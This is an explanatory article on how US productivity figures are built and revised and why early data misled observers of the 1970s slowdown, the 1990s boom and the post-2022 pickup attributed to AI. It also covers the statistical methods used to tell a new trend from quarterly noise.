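# Misreading early productivity statistics as evidence of technological acceleration

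## What productivity figures measure, and the record since 1973

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for changes in prices. In the long run, its growth largely determines how fast wages and living standards can rise, so when that growth speeds up, people ask whether a new technology is the cause. Americans asked this about computers and the internet in the late 1990s, and about artificial intelligence (AI) after productivity growth began to pick up after 2022. Both times they had to rely on early figures. Such figures swing from quarter to quarter and respond to recessions and recoveries as well as to new technology, and statisticians keep revising them for years.

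The growth rates in dispute differ by only a point or two, but at 1.4 percent a year output per hour doubles in about 50 years, while at 2.8 percent it quadruples. Economists expect real wages to grow with productivity because, as Blinder explained in *The Internet and the New Economy* (2000), profits are squeezed if wages grow faster and swell if they grow more slowly, and neither can continue indefinitely. Wages and productivity are less closely linked than this suggests. Workers' share of nonfarm business output was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in his speech *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (2026) that the productivity slowdown of the 1970s contributed to that decade's mix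 of stagnation and inflation, and that the later boom contributed to the prosperity and low inflation of the 1990s.

### Output per hour and its parts

The US productivity figure reported in the news usually covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, general government, private households and nonprofit institutions serving households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook page *Office of Productivity and Technology* explains that the last three are excluded because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what their workers earn. Measured output therefore moves with measured input, and productivity hardly seems to grow. The hours counted include those of owners and unpaid family members as well as employees.

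Suppose an economy produces $1,000,000 of goods and services in a year, at constant prices, from 20,000 hours of work. Output per hour is $50. The next year output rises 3 percent, to $1,030,000, and hours rise 1 percent, to 20,200. Output per hour is now $50.99, about 2 percent more. Productivity growth is therefore roughly output growth minus hours growth, and a cut in hours raises it just as a rise in output does.

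The bureau reports quarterly productivity growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. On December 8, 2026, it put third-quarter growth at 4.9 percent. Output per hour had risen about 1.2 percent during those three months (1.012 to the fourth power is roughly 1.049) and was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Annualizing also magnifies errors, so a 0.25 percent error in one quarter's output moves the headline rate by about one percentage point.

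Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same workers and equipment yield more. Economists separate these with growth accounting, a method that goes back to a 1957 article by Robert Solow. In the version the bureau uses,

growth of labor productivity ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + (labor's share of income × growth of labor composition).

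The middle term is the contribution of capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked. Labor composition is the skills and experience of the workforce. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that measured growth in labor and capital does not account for. If, in the example above, capital earns 40 percent of income, capital per hour grows 2.5 percent, and the workforce's skills and experience stay the same, capital deepening contributes 1 percentage point of the 2 percent growth and TFP growth contributes the other.

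Statisticians calculate total factor productivity (TFP) growth as a remainder, the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain. It therefore includes the effects of better technology, better management, economies of scale, and the movement of workers and capital to more productive firms, as well as errors in measuring output or inputs. Capital deepening also partly reflects technology. When computers become cheaper and better, firms buy more of them, and part of the benefit is counted as capital deepening. Separating TFP from capital deepening is useful, but neither measure isolates the effect of an invention.

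Trend growth is the underlying rate that remains after taking out short-run swings, and economists can only estimate it. A technological acceleration is a lasting rise in productivity growth caused by new technology, whereas a level gain raises growth only while it is taking place. If a tool makes every worker 5 percent more productive and takes five years to spread, growth runs about a percentage point higher for five years and then returns to its old rate, though output per hour stays 5 percent above where it would have been. During those five years, the aggregate figures could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

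### The averages, and where to cut them

*Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the averages for the first three periods below, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data for the whole business sector, including farms. The last two rows cover nonfarm business only. The 2004–19 average combines about 1.7 percent a year for 2004–07, calculated from the index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, with the bureau's figure of 1.5 percent for 2007–19. The TFP figures in the last two rows also come from the bureau but cover slightly different years.

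| Period | Labor productivity growth, % a year | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 3.34 | 2.16 |
| 1973–95 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26 (nonfarm: 3.1) | 1.65 |
| 2004–19 | about 1.5 | 0.6 (2007–19) |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 1.0 (2019–25) |

Productivity growth in the current cycle looks strong compared with the previous cycle, but ordinary compared with the nonfarm average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. It is well below the 1995–2004 pace.

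Many published averages divide the years differently, which can hide changes in growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) usually follows business cycles, so its TFP release of March 2026 uses the periods 1990–2000, 2000–07, 2007–19 and 2019–25. On the FRED index, labor productivity grew 2.2 percent a year in 1990–2000 and 2.7 percent in 2000–07. The boom nearly disappears in these averages because the slow early 1990s lower the first and the slow years after 2004 lower the second. An older table, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* (MFP, multifactor productivity, is another name for TFP), uses 1981–97, 1997–2005 and 2005–18. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) also dates the boom from 1997 to 2005. Comparing "the 1990s boom" across two sources therefore requires checking the end years first.

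### From the slowdown to the AI years

For 25 years after the Second World War, output per hour grew by more than 3 percent a year. Around 1973 the rate fell by more than half. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounted for about nine-tenths of the drop, while the contribution of capital deepening fell only from 0.97 to 0.79 percentage points. Economists have blamed oil prices, regulation, weaker research spending and the fading benefits of the interstate highways, but Baily and colleagues report that no consensus has emerged. People were also slow to notice the change. Blinder recalled that for years after 1973, economists, executives, workers and policymakers kept making decisions based on the earlier trend.

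By the 1980s businesses were buying computers, but productivity growth was still poor. In the *New York Times Book Review* of July 12, 1987, Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line is often misquoted; the exact wording is in *Solow's computer age quote*, a blog post by Stand-Up Economist, who found the printed page. Baily and colleagues call the remark pithy but inaccurate, because computers were not everywhere. They were still too small a share of the capital stock to have raised average national productivity much.

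Then growth picked up, and with it came talk of a "new economy" in which technology had permanently raised the pace. A July 1997 Los Angeles Times editorial, *'New Economy' Taking the Stage*, called this the big question of the day and judged that the country was not quite ready to throw out the old economic models. Politicians were less careful. *What was the 'New Economy'?*, a paper given to the Business History Conference, quotes Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers telling Congress, "We are growing faster than ever before." If he meant output per hour, today's data do not support the claim, since they show slightly faster growth in 1948–73. Writing in June 2000, Blinder put productivity growth at 0.9 percent a year for the four years to the end of 1996 and 2.7 percent for the four years to the third quarter of 1999. He thought a higher trend likely but could not yet assert it with confidence,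 and he left the question of the internet's role to economic historians.

The optimists were right on the main point, that the boom was real. In today's data, nonfarm output per hour grew about 3.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, twice the rate of the years before. It grew faster after the dot-com crash (3.5 percent a year in 2000–04) than before it (2.8 percent in 1995–2000). Information technology was the main cause. Growth fell back to 1.7 percent a year after 2004, some years before the financial crisis could have contributed, and stayed low through the 2010s.

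The latest pickup in productivity growth followed a decline in 2022. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, as of March 2026, shows productivity falling 1.5 percent that year and then rising 2.1, 2.9 and 2.2 percent in the next three. Growth to 2025 averages 2.4 percent a year when measured from 2022, but only 1.4 percent when measured from 2021, which is similar to the slow growth of the 2010s. Some of the recovery may therefore have only made up for the 2022 decline, though that does not make the recovery illusory.

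There are better reasons than the base year to take the pickup seriously. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports that the economy grew about 2.5 percent a year for three years while employment growth slowed to near zero. But it finds only modest growth in TFP after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and machines, and concludes that the evidence for a new high-growth period is not yet strong. In May, St. Louis Fed president Musalem updated Solow's line in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change...* (2026), saying that he saw AI everywhere but in the aggregate productivity statistics. The 4.9 percent third-quarter figure, the highest since 2020, came afterward, and economists still dispute how much of the pickup AI explains.

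### Four ways to misread the figures

A real acceleration can go unnoticed. In September 1996, with the boom already under way, official data put average productivity growth for 1989–95 at 0.89 percent a year. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that decades of revisions had raised that average to 1.51 percent by June 2026. Observers in 1996 had good reason, given the figures available, to think that little was changing, and the San Francisco Fed notes that people recognized the surge only once it was well advanced.

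Productivity figures can also suggest an acceleration that isn't happening. Blinder reviewed the four-year averages and found surges in 1977–78, 1983–86 and 1990–92. Each followed a recession, when businesses expand output quickly without hiring many new workers, and each later reversed. The 1983–86 surge was as big as the one Blinder was looking at in 2000, which turned out to be a boom, so size alone could not distinguish a boom from a rebound. Blinder was more hopeful about the later surge because it had not followed a recession.

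Crediting the wrong cause is a separate mistake, and people can make it even when they have the trend right. Blinder pointed out that the slowdown of the 1970s began almost exactly when the personal computer was invented, yet no one blames the computer. Taken alone, the fact that growth rose in the late 1990s as the internet spread was no better as evidence of cause. The cause matters because forecasts depend on it. A rebound from recession should fade within a few years, a one-time reorganization of shops and warehouses should fade once most firms have done it, and a technology that keeps improving might go on adding to growth for much longer.

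The remaining error is to expect a real acceleration to last too long. A forecaster in 2004 had nine years of fast growth to go on, far more than anyone has for the AI years, and predicting more of the same seemed sensible. If nonfarm output per hour had kept growing at 3.1 percent a year, it would have been about a quarter higher in 2019 than it was.

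## How the figures are built and revised

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates productivity, which no agency measures directly, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimate of output and its own estimate of hours worked. Both agencies publish before complete records exist and keep revising their estimates for years. Many revisions are trivial, but a few have turned an apparent acceleration into a slowdown, or the reverse.

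### From source data to a growth rate

BEA starts with what households, businesses, governments and foreigners spend on American output, then divides by price indexes to convert dollars into quantities. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, report that BEA uses components of the consumer price index for about 57 percent of business output. If the index for a service overstates inflation by a percentage point, the measured output and productivity of that service both grow a point too slowly. BLS then narrows the total to nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024.

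The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates hours worked mainly from a monthly survey of employers' payrolls, according to its technical notes. The survey counts jobs rather than people, and hours paid rather than hours worked. BLS therefore subtracts paid leave, using a separate compensation survey, and adds off-the-clock work, using a survey of households. The household survey also supplies the hours of the self-employed and of unpaid family workers. BLS also subtracts the hours of nonprofit employees, assuming that their share of an industry's hours equals their share of its pay.

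Output and hours come from different sources, so their errors may not cancel. If output grows 3 percent and hours grow 1 percent, productivity grows 2 percent. But if BEA overstates output growth by half a percentage point and BLS understates hours growth by the same amount, measured productivity growth will be 3 percent, one and a half times the true rate.

### The revision cycle

Each quarter's figure goes through several rounds of correction.

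| Stage | Timing | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | About five weeks after the quarter ends | Uses BEA's earliest GDP estimate and the payroll survey |
| Revised estimate | About a month later | Adds BEA's second GDP estimate and later payroll data |
| Payroll benchmark | Once a year (March in 2026) | Tax records replace survey estimates of the number of jobs |
| Annual update | Once a year (late September in 2025 and 2026) | Fuller data on output, usually for several past years |
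| Comprehensive revision | About every five years | New definitions and methods, sometimes applied to decades of data |

The payroll benchmark affects measured productivity by revising hours worked. The monthly payroll survey covers only a sample of employers, so once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) corrects it with a nearly complete job count from unemployment insurance records. According to Anderson and Kliesen, the correction averaged 0.2 percent of payroll jobs from 1984 to 2004, a third of its average size in the previous two decades. If output and the average workweek stay the same, lowering the job count by 0.2 percent raises productivity growth over the preceding year by about 0.2 percentage points. The benchmark that BLS incorporated into the productivity figures in March 2026 was later used as an argument in the dispute over AI.

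Annual updates mostly change the output figures. After BEA's 2025 update, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated nonfarm business productivity back to the start of 2020. The two largest revisions lowered growth in the first quarter of 2024 by 1.1 percentage points and raised growth in the second by 0.9. Growth for 2024 as a whole stayed at 2.8 percent. When statisticians lower their estimate of productivity in one quarter, they reduce growth for that quarter and increase it for the next, so two large revisions can leave annual growth almost unchanged.

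The update lowered productivity growth much more for nonfinancial corporations, which account for about half of GDP, cutting their 2024 figure from 4.3 percent to 2.6 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate for the same sector in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 8.9 percent, could also be revised substantially.

### The third quarter of 2026, from 3.6 to 4.9 percent

On November 5, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026. Output had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent, which gave productivity growth of 3.6 percent, the figure in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). On December 8, BLS raised its estimate of output growth to 4.9 percent and lowered its estimate of hours growth to zero, which brought productivity growth to 4.9 percent. The output revision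 accounted for 1.2 points of the 1.3-point increase.

The extra output came from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because of higher estimates of investment and consumer spending. This 0.9-point revision to GDP became a 1.2-point revision to nonfarm business output because the sector is only about three-quarters of the economy. If the sector produced nearly all the extra output, its growth rate rises by about 0.9 ÷ 0.76, or 1.2 points.

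BEA revised real GDP growth up by 0.9 points. Of that, 0.6 points came from raising its estimate of current-dollar GDP growth from 5.6 to 6.2 percent. The other 0.3 points, about a third of the revision, came from a lower estimate of inflation rather than from extra spending, and would disappear if BEA later returned to its earlier inflation estimate.

Before annualizing, the two estimates of output per hour differ by only about 0.3 percent, but that was enough to turn a good quarter into the best since 2020. Growth over longer periods changed much less than the annualized quarterly rate. BLS revised four-quarter growth from 2.1 to 2.4 percent and the average since late 2019 from 2.2 to 2.3 percent. It revised manufacturing productivity down, from a 0.3 percent rise to a 0.5 percent fall.

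Revisions of this kind are ordinary, as the table of recent quarters shows. Growth in the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9 percent, and Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* (2026) reported no change to it in the next release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first put fourth-quarter growth at 2.8 percent, but the later release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* put it at 1.8 percent. For the first quarter of 2026, Quartz (2026) reported a cut from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, mainly because of a revision to output. Growth in the second quarter was revised up from 1.4 to 2.1 percent in the first productivity release after BEA's annual update.

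| Quarter | First figure, % | Later figure, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| First, 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 | +1.3 |

The typical change is 0.7 percentage points, but the average of the five quarters rises only from 2.7 percent to 2.8 percent. None of the later figures is final, since all of them are still subject to annual and comprehensive revisions.

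### What happened to 1973, 1995 and 1996

Economists study revisions by comparing vintages, which are versions of a data series as it stood on different publication dates. Anderson and Kliesen, who worked at the St. Louis Fed, traced the vintages for some of the years when trend growth seems to have changed. Accurate early data would have helped most in those years.

The first published estimate of productivity growth for 1973, the conventional start of the long slowdown, was about 3 percent. Later editions of the *Economic Report of the President*, the White House's yearly survey of the economy, gave a much lower figure. The estimate began to rise again in the late 1980s, and by 2005 it was higher than the original. The sharp slowdown that a reader in the early 1980s would have seen in 1973 itself was therefore absent from the data by 2005. Average growth over the two decades after 1973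 remained weak through all these revisions, but the date of the break is less certain than the usual "since 1973" suggests.

The mid-1990s misled people twice. Figures published for the first three quarters of 1995 suggested that productivity was accelerating. By the middle of 1996 revisions had cut growth in 1995 to less than 1 percent, which looked like a deceleration. The early figures for 1996 were also poor, between 0.5 and 1.5 percent in releases from 1996 and 1997, and these turned out to be far too low. Published data for the two years gave no hint of an acceleration until the third quarter of 1997, and no clear evidence until the middle of 1998. Someone who trusted the statistics would have believed in a boom in 1995, given up on it in 1996 and come back to it in 1998, by which time it was about three years old. (Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, did not trust them.)

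Much of the information that arrived late was about services. The first data for the 1990s showed no acceleration in service industries, but by 2005 revised data suggested that trend productivity growth in services had more than doubled around 1995. As Anderson and Kliesen recount, the economist Zvi Griliches had pointed to the reason in 1994. Good source data on manufacturing arrive quickly, so statisticians revise manufacturing figures early and often. For many services, they have to extrapolate and interpolate until better data arrive, sometimes years later. An early figure that hardly changes between releases may therefore be a poor one that statisticians don't yet have new data to revise.

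### New rules for measuring output

Fuller records explain only part of the revisions to the 1990s figures. BEA also changed its methods twice, and both changes affected how large the boom looked.

Until 1996 BEA's main measure of real output valued every year's production at the prices of one base year, most recently 1987. This method overstates growth after the base year when some prices fall fast, because buyers shift toward the goods that are getting cheaper while the calculation keeps valuing those goods at their old, high prices. For example, suppose computers make up $50 of every $1,000 of output in the base year. Some years later computers cost a quarter as much and firms buy four times as many, while everything else stays the same, so spending is still $50 on computers and $950 on everything else. The next year the number of computers grows 30 percent and everything else grows 2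 percent. At current prices, output grows 3.4 percent. At base-year prices, the computers count as $200 of output before that year's growth, and total output grows 6.9 percent.

Chain weights remove most of this distortion. Statisticians calculate growth between each pair of adjacent years using those two years' prices, then link the yearly growth rates into one series. The switch lowers growth in the years after the old base year and raises it in the years before, when computers were more expensive than in the base year and the old method gave them too little weight. That is a likely reason for the big cut to 1995, and Anderson and Kliesen think the switch was particularly significant in the upgrade to 1973. The effect was discouraging for anyone looking for a new era in early 1996, since the recent past now looked slower and the distant past faster. It was large partly because official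 quality-adjusted computer prices were falling so quickly.

The second change, in October 1999, concerned software. BEA had treated the software a company bought like electricity, as a cost used up in making something else, so it added nothing to GDP beyond whatever the company went on to sell. From then on, BEA counted software as investment, a final product like a machine.

Adding a category of output raises the level of productivity, but it raises growth only if the new category grows faster than the rest, as software did. Suppose other output rises 2 percent, from $1,000 to $1,020, while software rises 15 percent, from $20 to $23. Total growth is 2.25 percent. Counting software doesn't change the number of hours worked, so the whole extra quarter-point is added to productivity growth. Measured productivity outside manufacturing gained the most. In estimates by William Gullickson and Michael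 Harper that Anderson and Kliesen cite, service industries contributed nothing to growth in total factor productivity before the revision, but afterward nonmanufacturing contributed 0.5 points a year in 1990–95 and 0.6 in 1995–99.

BEA applied the new treatment of software back to 1959, which raised measured growth in the slow years as well as the fast ones. The FRED Blog shows that average productivity growth for 1989–95 was 0.89 percent a year in the September 1996 data, 1.40 percent in the February 2000 data and 1.51 percent in the June 2026 data. More than four-fifths of the upward revision therefore came within four years, from the software change together with other statistical changes. Compounded over the period, the full revision makes output per hour in 1995 about 4 percent higher than people thought at the time.

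These numbers are only partial evidence that the statistics missed the computer boom, though people often cite them as proof. Some of the increase comes from a new definition of output rather than from finding production that the old definition should have caught. Most of 1989–95 also falls before the boom, so a higher figure for those years raises the baseline and makes the later acceleration smaller.

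Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist and prominent skeptic about the new economy, recalled in *Technology and Economic Performance in the American Economy* (2002) that analysts had grown used to productivity growth of 1.1 percent a year for 1972–95, the rate in data available before 1999. The revisions of late 1999 raised that rate to 1.5 percent. Growth of nearly 3 percent in 1996–2000 was an acceleration of almost 1.9 points from the old baseline, but almost 1.5 points from the revised one. Roughly a fifth of the apparent acceleration was therefore what Gordon called "an illusion based on a change in the measuring rod," which came from comparing new data with a remembered number from old data.

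Newspapers and speeches tend to quote the latest growth rate next to a historical average that the writer learned years earlier, and nothing in the two numbers shows that they come from different vintages. Taking both numbers from the same release avoids this mistake.

### The cut of 2001 and the recovery of 2003

Revisions in 1998 and 1999 raised the estimates for the most recent years, and the 2000 revision left them unchanged. In the summer of 2001, with the economy in recession, BEA cut them. Anderson and Kliesen found that this revision lowered estimated productivity growth over the nine quarters to early 2001 from 3.05 percent a year to 2.28 percent. Estimated output growth fell by 0.68 points, and estimated hours growth rose slightly.

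Skeptics took the downward revision as vindication. *Is the "New Economy" More Productive?*, an article in the left-leaning economics magazine *Dollars & Sense*, reported that growth for 1999 and 2000 had been revised from 3.4 percent to 2.6 percent and argued that the boom had been nothing special. The enthusiasts had indeed relied on estimates that were later cut. After a smaller cut in 2002, however, BEA in 2003 raised its estimate of growth over the nine quarters to early that year from 2.87 to 3.60 percent. Current data show productivity growing faster in 2000–04 than in the late 1990s. Like the enthusiasts, the skeptics of 2001 had treated the latest estimates as final.

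### How far to trust a first estimate

Anderson and Kliesen compared the first published figure for each quarter from mid-1985 to early 2005 with the figure available in 2005. The first figure for one-quarter growth in nonfarm business productivity was higher by 0.34 points on average. Upward and downward revisions partly cancel in that average; the mean absolute revision, which ignores direction, was 1.84 points. For growth over four quarters, the corresponding numbers were 0.02 and 1.02. The absolute revisions are more useful than the 0.34-point average, which is somewhat suspect because the average revisions to output and hours in the same table imply a small bias in the opposite direction.

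The revisions are very large compared with the acceleration people were trying to detect. Productivity growth rose by about a point and a half after 1995, and the first estimate for a single quarter was typically off by more than that. The first estimate of four-quarter growth was typically off by about one point, or two-thirds of the acceleration. If revisions of that size still apply, the 2.4 percent growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 could easily be revised to 1.4 percent, about the pace of the 2010s, or to 3.4 percent, faster than during the boom.

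That may be too pessimistic for today's data. The period Anderson and Kliesen studied includes both the switch to chain weights and the new treatment of software. Revisions since 2025 have been smaller, though statisticians have had much less time to make them. But annual figures from earlier decades were no steadier than those of the 1990s. For many of the years between 1959 and 2003, the highest and lowest growth rates printed in different editions of the *Economic Report of the President* differ by 2 percentage points or more.

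Averaging over a longer period reduces some errors far more than others. If the latest estimate of output per hour is half a percent too high, the error adds about 2 points to one quarter's annualized growth, half a point to growth over a year, and only 0.1 points a year to growth over five years. But if the accounts leave out a fast-growing kind of output, measured growth is too low every year, and the average is too low by just as much. That is how even a multi-year average, such as the one for 1989–95, could be revised up by 0.6 points.

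Analysts would lose little from revisions they could predict, and over a few weeks they can partly predict them, because BEA publishes its new GDP figures before BLS recalculates productivity. For the third quarter of 2026, the two releases were 13 days apart. Economists who had seen the GDP upgrade expected productivity growth of 4.5 percent, according to Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. The first estimate had been 3.6 percent and the revised figure was 4.9 percent, so they foresaw about two-thirds of the change. They also foresaw the direction of the first-quarter revision. They expected 0.5 percent, and Quartz reported a first estimate of 0.8 percent and a revised figure of 0.3 percent.

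The larger revisions that come later are harder to foresee. Anderson and Kliesen list twelve annual revisions from 1994 to 2005, each covering nine quarters of productivity growth. The revisions averaged 0.32 percentage points in size, but increases and cuts nearly cancelled out, leaving a mean of −0.04. Growth was revised down three times in a row in 1994–96 and up three times in a row in 1997–99, but twelve cases are too few to show whether such streaks are more than chance. An analyst who concluded from the late 1990s that official figures run low, and so added a few tenths to the growth rate published in early 2001, would have made the estimate less accurate, because the largest cut on the list came soon after.

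## Telling a new trend from quarterly noise

Even with final figures, an analyst would struggle to see a change in trend, because productivity growth swings much more from quarter to quarter than the trend moves. A simple description is

growth in a quarter = trend growth + noise,

where the trend changes slowly and the noise averages zero. If the trend holds still for n quarters, average growth over those quarters equals the trend plus the average noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one quarter. If each quarter's noise is independent of the others, the variances add up, so the sum of the noise has variance nσ² and the average has variance σ²/n. The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true trend, is therefore σ/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many quarters.

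### How long the wait is

Suppose quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points at an annual rate, so its average over n quarters has a standard error of 3/√n. Analysts often look for a difference of at least two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. A one-point rise in the trend is that large when 2 × 3/√n = 1, which gives n = 36 quarters, or nine years, about the length of the 1990s boom.

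Even 36 quarters is optimistic. By then the analyst has only an even chance of detecting the rise, since noise is as likely to push the measured rise below the threshold as above it. The calculation also treats the old trend as known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the 88 quarters of 1973–95, the wait grows to 61 quarters. But growth after 1995 rose by about 1.5 points rather than one, which shortens the wait to 16 quarters with a known old trend and 20 with an estimated one. By these estimates, even someone with perfect data could not have been confident of the boom before about 2000.

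The answer depends heavily on σ, the standard deviation of quarterly growth. Kahn and Rich (2003), in the New York Fed study *Tracking the New Economy*, put it at 4.2 points for 1948–73, 3.0 for 1974–95 and 2.5 from 1996 on. The later figures for the five quarters in the revisions table above have a standard deviation of 2.0. But five observations are consistent with a true value anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.8, so 3 is still a reasonable working figure.

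| Standard deviation, points | Quarters until a one-point rise equals two standard errors | Quarters for a 1.5-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1948–73) | 71 | 32 |
| 3.0 (1974–95) | 36 | 16 |
| 2.5 (1996–2002) | 25 | 12 |
| 2.0 (five recent quarters) | 16 | 8 |

A new trend can be detected sooner if the noise reverses. If the only noise is one-quarter errors in the level of output per hour, each error cancels out of average growth unless it falls at the beginning or end of the period, so the standard error after n quarters is σ/n instead of σ/√n. With σ at 3, a one-point rise would stand out after six quarters. If only half the variance came from noise that reverses, it would take 19 quarters.

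Some of the noise reverses. Roberts (2000) estimated in *Estimates of the Productivity Trend Using Time-Varying Parameter Techniques*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, that about half of any gap between productivity and its trend closes each quarter. If reversing noise made up half the variance, a strong quarter would tend to precede a weak one, with a correlation of about −0.25 between neighboring quarters. But Roberts found little correlation of any kind. Much of the quarterly variation seems to consist of small gains and losses in the level of productivity that neither reverse nor repeat. The realistic wait is therefore closer to 36 quarters than to 19.

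### Testing for a break at an unknown date

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows when the trend changed. In practice, people look at a chart, choose the date when growth seems to speed up, and compare average growth before and after it. With dozens of possible dates, some will show a large difference by chance.

*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews the tests econometricians had developed for this problem. The analyst splits the sample at every possible date, measures how strongly the averages before and after differ, and keeps the largest result. That result must pass a higher threshold to allow for the search across dates. For a single average and a 10 percent risk of a false alarm, the threshold is about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a date chosen in advance, so detecting a shift of the same size takes more than two and a half times as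 much data.

Hansen applied the methods to durable-goods manufacturing. Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity* describes the series as monthly, from 1947 to April 2001. When noise doesn't reverse, the precision of an average growth rate depends on the number of years covered, so more frequent observations don't improve it. Durable-goods manufacturing also includes computer makers, so a break there would not establish one in the whole economy.

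For the wider economy, French (2001), in *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity*, tested data from 1959 to the end of 1998 and found only one significant break, in 1973. After adjustment for that break, the most likely date for another was 1991, but the evidence for it was less than half as strong as the threshold required.

This is weak evidence against a boom because the test could not have picked 1995. Such tests usually exclude break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, which would leave too few observations for one of the two averages. French searched for breaks only up to the second quarter of 1993. In a sample starting in 1959, a test with 15 percent cutoffs can pick mid-1995 only if the data run to about the end of 2001.

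Even data through 2003 did not settle whether the trend had changed. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, tested for a break in the trend of nonfarm labor productivity over 1948–2003 and got a p-value of about 10 percent, meaning that a steady trend would produce evidence at least that strong about one time in ten. For the business sector including farms, the p-value was about 1 percent. Both tests allowed for only one break, so they are poor at detecting a slowdown in 1973 followed by a speedup in 1995, because the slow and fast years after 1973 partly offset each other in the average.

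### Updating the trend a little at a time

Instead of asking whether the trend has broken, an analyst can let it move a little every year and keep a running estimate. The usual tool is the Kalman filter. In the version that Edge and colleagues used, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate).

The number λ, called the gain, is the share of each surprise that the analyst treats as a change in trend. It depends on φ, the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

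λ = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1).

Their main value was 0.115 a year, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so a typical yearly change in trend is about an eighth the size of a typical year's noise. If the old estimate is 1.2 percent and growth comes in at 2.8 percent, the estimate rises only to 1.4 percent. If the trend has risen permanently, the estimate reflects less than half of the increase after five years.

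A higher gain would speed this up but also let more noise into the estimate, and the data provide little evidence about which gain is right. In an earlier study by Laubach and Williams, the 90 percent confidence interval for the gain included zero, which would mean that the trend never changes.

Edge and colleagues ran the filter on the figures available each January. Its estimate of trend growth was 1.3 percent in 1995, 1.0 percent in 1997, 1.4 percent in 1999, 1.9 percent in 2000 and 2.2 percent in 2001. An analyst using it would have seen no meaningful increase until 2000. Most of that year's half-point jump came from the revised accounts, since growth of 2.8 percent in 1999 would alone have added less than 0.2 points.

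The filter's slow response contributed to the delay, along with bad data. Run on revised data from 2004, the same filter gives 1.7 percent for 1995 and 1.8 percent for 1999. Better figures would have put the level nearer the truth throughout, but they would have shown almost no acceleration by early 1999 because there had been too few fast years to move such a slow filter much.

Roberts used a more elaborate filter that tracked hours and productivity together and separated one-time changes in the level of productivity from changes in its growth rate. It put trend growth at 2.7 percent in the second quarter of 2000. Its estimate for the end of 1998 was 2.0 percent using only data up to that date and 2.5 percent with later data added. The estimated trend also rose and then fell back in 1985–86 and 1992, episodes Roberts called "false dawns". How far the estimate moved depended on how variable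 Roberts assumed the trend to be. Assuming more variability, at the limit of what the data allowed, raised the estimate for 2000 to 3.5 percent.

These calculations used revised data and settings estimated from the whole period, so they overstate how well an analyst could have done at the time. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, separated the effect of revisions from that of waiting for later years' data. Using annual data to 2022, they found that about two-thirds of the initial uncertainty about a year's trend, measured as variance, remained after all the revisions to that year's labor productivity figure. Twelve more years of data reduced that share to about a quarter. Early estimates tended to show changes in trend a few years late and sometimes showed false ones around recessions.

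Official estimates of trend growth can change even when estimates of actual growth don't. The Congressional Budget Office first put trend growth in total factor productivity (TFP) for 2010 at 1.2 percent, later lowered it to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0 percent. Goto and colleagues point out that the published estimate of actual TFP growth for that year stayed at around 3 percent throughout.

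### Switching between two growth rates

The third method assumes that the trend has only two possible rates, high and low, and calculates the probability of each. Kahn and Rich estimate the two rates and the dates of the switches from the data. Later estimates from their model put the rates at 2.9 and 1.3 percent.

A single excellent quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. If quarterly noise has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 4.9 percent growth reported for the third quarter of 2025 is about 1.6 times as likely under the high rate as under the low one. Someone who had given the high rate a 10 percent chance should therefore raise that to about 15 percent.

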